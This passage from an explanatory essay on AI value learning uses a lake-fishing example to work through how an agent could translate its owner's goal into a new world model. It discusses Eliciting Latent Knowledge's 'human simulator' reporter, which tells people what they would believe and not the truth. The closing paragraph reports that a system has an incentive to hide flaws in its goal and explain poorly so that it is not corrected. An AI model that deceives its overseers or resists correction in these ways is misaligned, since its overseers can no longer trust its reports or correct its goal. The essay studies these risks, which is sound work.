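When a new translation turns up, the agent needs the old questions and answers to check how well the translation explains those answers. A posterior of "native only: 99.9%" doesn't show what a goal that counts stocked fish as a loss would have predicted. With the questions and answers, the agent can calculate that this goal predicted all three answers as well as "native only" did.

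Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, in work on growing awareness, which studies how people should revise their beliefs when they learn of possibilities they had never considered. Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities keep the same odds relative to each other, so "native only" would stay 729 times as probable as "count both". The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The stored answers help with this, but the designer still has to choose a prior.

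Soares had suggested returning to the training data after a change of world model. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) works out a similar idea for stored records whose labels depend on a definition that later changes:

1. Find the records that the change could affect.
2. Relabel them automatically wherever the new definition can be computed from the stored data.
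3. Set aside the ambiguous records, such as those with missing information or those that need expert judgement.
4. Ask people about a selected few of these.

If the owner announced that only native fish count, the agent could relabel every plan that has hatchery records and ask her about only some of the others. This would save effort, but the framework starts from a new definition that someone has already supplied, and the lake agent still has to find out what that definition should be.

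The agent must also record what the owner saw. Suppose an old question compared 10 native fish with a mix of 5 native and 10 stocked fish, but the display showed only the totals, 10 and 15. Her choice of 15 is then no evidence about whether stocked fish should count. An agent that reinterpreted the question from hatchery records alone would wrongly multiply the odds in favour of "count both" by nine.

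### Describing plans that the owner can judge

The owner can't compare plans that only the agent understands. The agent has to restate them in her terms and do so truthfully, which is the subject of Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using only cases in which people can check the answers. Training could produce either of two reporters:

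- A direct translator reads off from the system's world model where the diamond is and restates this in human terms.
- A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

Both answer every training question correctly, but they give different answers if a thief tampers with the camera.

Suppose the lake's hatchery clips a fin on each of its fish, and the owner has checked the agent's counts on clipped fish. A new plan uses unclipped stock. A direct translator reports 10 stocked fish, but a human simulator reports 10 native fish, because the owner would take them for native. If she approves the plan because of the simulator's report, the agent learns the wrong lesson about what she wants.

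Penalising complicated reporters doesn't reliably solve this. The human simulator needs only a model of the person, which stays the same size, but the direct translator has to cover the agent's whole world model and can become more complicated as that model grows. When the agent adopts a more detailed world model, the penalty may therefore favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

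In a related result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. This is because an agent that gives the answers people would judge true can earn the same feedback as an honest one. Such training may still succeed, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

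Honest reporting would establish the facts, such as how many fish came from the hatchery, but not whether those fish should count. The lake is also an easy case because one old category splits neatly into two. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches in which the system's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones.

### Replies other than choosing a lake

An owner who chooses neither lake may find them equally good, may not know what the difference would mean, or may have a goal that doesn't cover the case. The "About Equal" button of Bıyık and colleagues suits only the first situation.

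Confusing them can do harm. Suppose the agent assumes a stocked fish could be worth any fraction k of a native one. The two lakes in the first question are then equally good when 10 = 5 + 10k, so k is one half. If the owner presses "About Equal" because she has never thought about hatcheries, the agent infers that two stocked fish are worth one native fish. It would then replace 10 native fish with 21 stocked ones and count this as an improvement.

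| Reply | What the reply is evidence about | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "They are equally good" | The translation | Update the posterior |
| "I can't tell" | The description of the plans | Describe them better and ask again |
| "My goal doesn't settle this" | Whether the owner has a view yet | Keep all the translations, and explain more or wait |

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) draws a similar distinction for classifiers that may decline to answer. A case may be an outlier, unlike anything in the training data, or may fall in a region where the training labels conflict. A system can spot an outlier without labels, but it needs them to find a conflict. The lake agent could therefore recognise a lake without stocked fish as new before asking anything, because every old plan contained both kinds of fish in equal numbers. Only the owner's replies can show the agent that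 her view is unsettled, so she needs a way to tell it that.

### Which disagreements matter

A detailed world model allows a great many translations. The agent should concentrate on those that recommend different actions, as value of information does.

With the scores in the first table and even odds, the lake with 10 native fish has an expected score of 15 and the mixed lake 12.5. The owner's answer, which is 90% reliable, raises the expected score from 15 to 16.75, so the question is worth 1.75. This calculation needs a common scale for the translations. The old answers provide one here, because every translation must reproduce the old scores. If "native only" gave each fish 1 point instead of 2, the two lakes would have equal expected scores before the question, and the question would be worth 2.0.

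The methods of Lindner and colleagues and of Wilde and colleagues search for reward functions that lead to different behaviour, so in principle they could compare translations in the same way. But their experiments kept the features fixed, and no method of this kind can generate a question about a disagreement that its hypotheses don't contain. If the only hypotheses were "count both" and "native only", the choice between an empty lake and one with 20 stocked fish would still appear settled.

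### Easy questions and unsettled meanings

Even an agent with a good list of translations may avoid the questions that matter most if it chooses questions by expected information gain. This criterion scores clear choices above near-ties because people answer near-ties unreliably. People also answer unreliably when they haven't decided what they want, so questions whose meaning is unsettled score low too.

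Suppose the agent is unsure about two things. The owner has thought about whether she wants more fish this year or next, and would answer that question with 90% reliability. She has never thought about hatcheries, so her answer to a question about stocked fish would be right only 55% of the time. At even odds, the question about timing is worth 0.531 bits and the one about stocked fish 0.007. After three consistent answers about timing, asking again is worth only 0.003 bits, so the question about stocked fish is now worth more. But if the agent asks only questions worth more than 0.01 bits, to save the owner effort, it stops without ever asking about stocked fish.

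The criterion is right about the answer the owner would give now. If she would be guessing, her answer carries no information, and an agent that treated guesses as evidence would be worse.

Part of the conflict disappears if she can reply that her goal doesn't settle the matter. Suppose there is an even chance that she has a settled view, and that she would give this reply 5% of the time if she has one and 80% of the time if she doesn't. Observing whether she gives the reply then gives an average of 0.48 bits of information about whether her view is settled. If she had to choose one of the lakes, and the two settled translations were equally likely, her choice would give no information about this. So the criterion can favour questions about unsettled meaning, provided that "unsettled" is one of the hypotheses and one of the available replies.

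### Explaining before asking

If the owner's view is unsettled, she may need to learn where the stocked fish come from and how they affect the native ones before she can settle it. Suppose an explanation would raise the reliability of her answer from 55% to 90%, and that it takes effort equivalent to 0.2 bits, while a question takes 0.1.

| Plan | Expected information in bits | Cost | Net value |
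|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 0.007 | 0.10 | −0.093 |
| Explain, then stop | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Explain, then ask | 0.531 | 0.30 | +0.231 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead does nothing here, because the explanation brings no answer, so its expected information gain is zero, and the question isn't worth asking without the explanation. Looking two steps ahead solves this case, as does treating an explanation and its question as a single option, which is roughly what Merker and colleagues do when they add a sentence to a query.

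But their sentences only direct attention to a feature that the person already understands. The hatchery explanation has to supply new facts, and the agent has to predict how much they will help. To make that prediction, the agent would need data on how people's answers change when they learn more. If the explanation either works fully or changes nothing, and the agent can't tell which, the explanation has to work about three times in four to offset the total penalty of 0.3 bits. An agent that assumed explanations never help would leave the owner uninformed.

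For a different purpose, Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. They expect this to be relatively easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what the person will think. They accept that people will often withhold judgement as a result. Such a critic could tell the owner that the fish she believes to be native came from a hatchery.

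The agent's explanation can also bias the owner's answer. Suppose the agent mentions only that stocked fish spread disease, and 90% of owners then choose the native lake, whichever translation they would otherwise have favoured. The answer then carries no information about the translation. But if the agent's choice model leaves out this influence, the agent still expects to gain 0.531 bits from the answer, and it will usually end up 90% sure of "native only".

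### Does an answer report a meaning or create one?

All these calculations assume that the owner's goal already has a correct translation, which her answers report with some noise. That is often plausible. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a hypothetical surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. An owner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules might approve the operation, and would be horrified by the result. Her wish for a living dog already determined the right answer, and she lacked only the fact that the dog would starve. Similarly, if the lake's owner wants a healthy ecosystem, this purpose and the facts about hatcheries may determine what she should answer.

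In other cases there may be no existing answer to report. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use death as an example. People once defined it as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went together with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Once surgeons could restart hearts, that was no longer true, and people generally adopted brain death as the definition. Franklin and colleagues use the term concept extrapolation for extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They note that parliaments spend much of their time doing this. A legislator who votes on a definition is making a decision, even if the old meaning limits the reasonable options.

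Psychologists have also found that people can form preferences while answering. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose one of two bets but set a higher price on the other, so their preference depends on how the question is asked. An agent that asked only for choices, or only for prices, would not detect this.

The agent could test for it by asking twice, with two honest explanations that stress different facts. If the owner reports a settled view and is right nine times in ten, her answers agree 82% of the time. If each explanation pushes her the opposite way with 90% reliability, they agree only 18% of the time. One disagreement therefore raises the odds that the explanations are deciding the matter by a factor of about 4.6. (She might also agree with herself only because she remembers her first answer, so the questions should be some time apart or use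 different lakes.)

If the owner's answers do create the meaning of her goal, the agent shouldn't treat them as ordinary evidence. Asking her 20 times can produce a narrow posterior by chance if she is guessing, and reliably produces one if she is being steered, but the agent hasn't discovered what her goal meant in either case. It would be more accurate to record her answer as a decision, together with what she had been told, so that she can revise it when she learns more. The drawback is that the agent can't rely on the translation as firmly and may have to ask again.

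*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues the opposite, that without a true boundary between "yes" and "no", it is unclear how anyone could guarantee that a system's answers are safe. One comment replies that the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. The system could answer "ambiguous" when the meaning doesn't settle a case, and a planner could keep to outcomes where the answer is clear. The reply seems right for many practical decisions. At the lake, the agent could keep the 10 native fish, which score well under all three goals in the first table. If the owner turned out to value both kinds equally, this caution would leave her with 11 fewer points than the lake of 1 native and 20 stocked fish.

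The agent has to recognise when its goal no longer has a clear meaning. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, although all three are simple geometric changes. Mirroring a diamond changes nothing that people value in it. The comment with the dog example concludes that a system would need to know a good deal about what people value to tell which changes go too far. According to another comment, a system could probably at least identify a limited set of clearly safe extensions, such as direct logical consequences of its training examples. The native-fish plan would not qualify, because every plan the owner had judged contained both kinds of fish.

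The agent also needs a reason to ask. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system has an incentive to hide a flaw in its goal if it expects its programmers to correct it, because the correction would make it less likely to achieve its current goal. An agent that already favours "count both" would predict that if it explains hatcheries well, it might no longer get to count the 20 stocked fish. It will explain and ask willingly only if it treats "count both" as a guess about what the owner wants, and scores its plans by whatever the right translation turns out to be.
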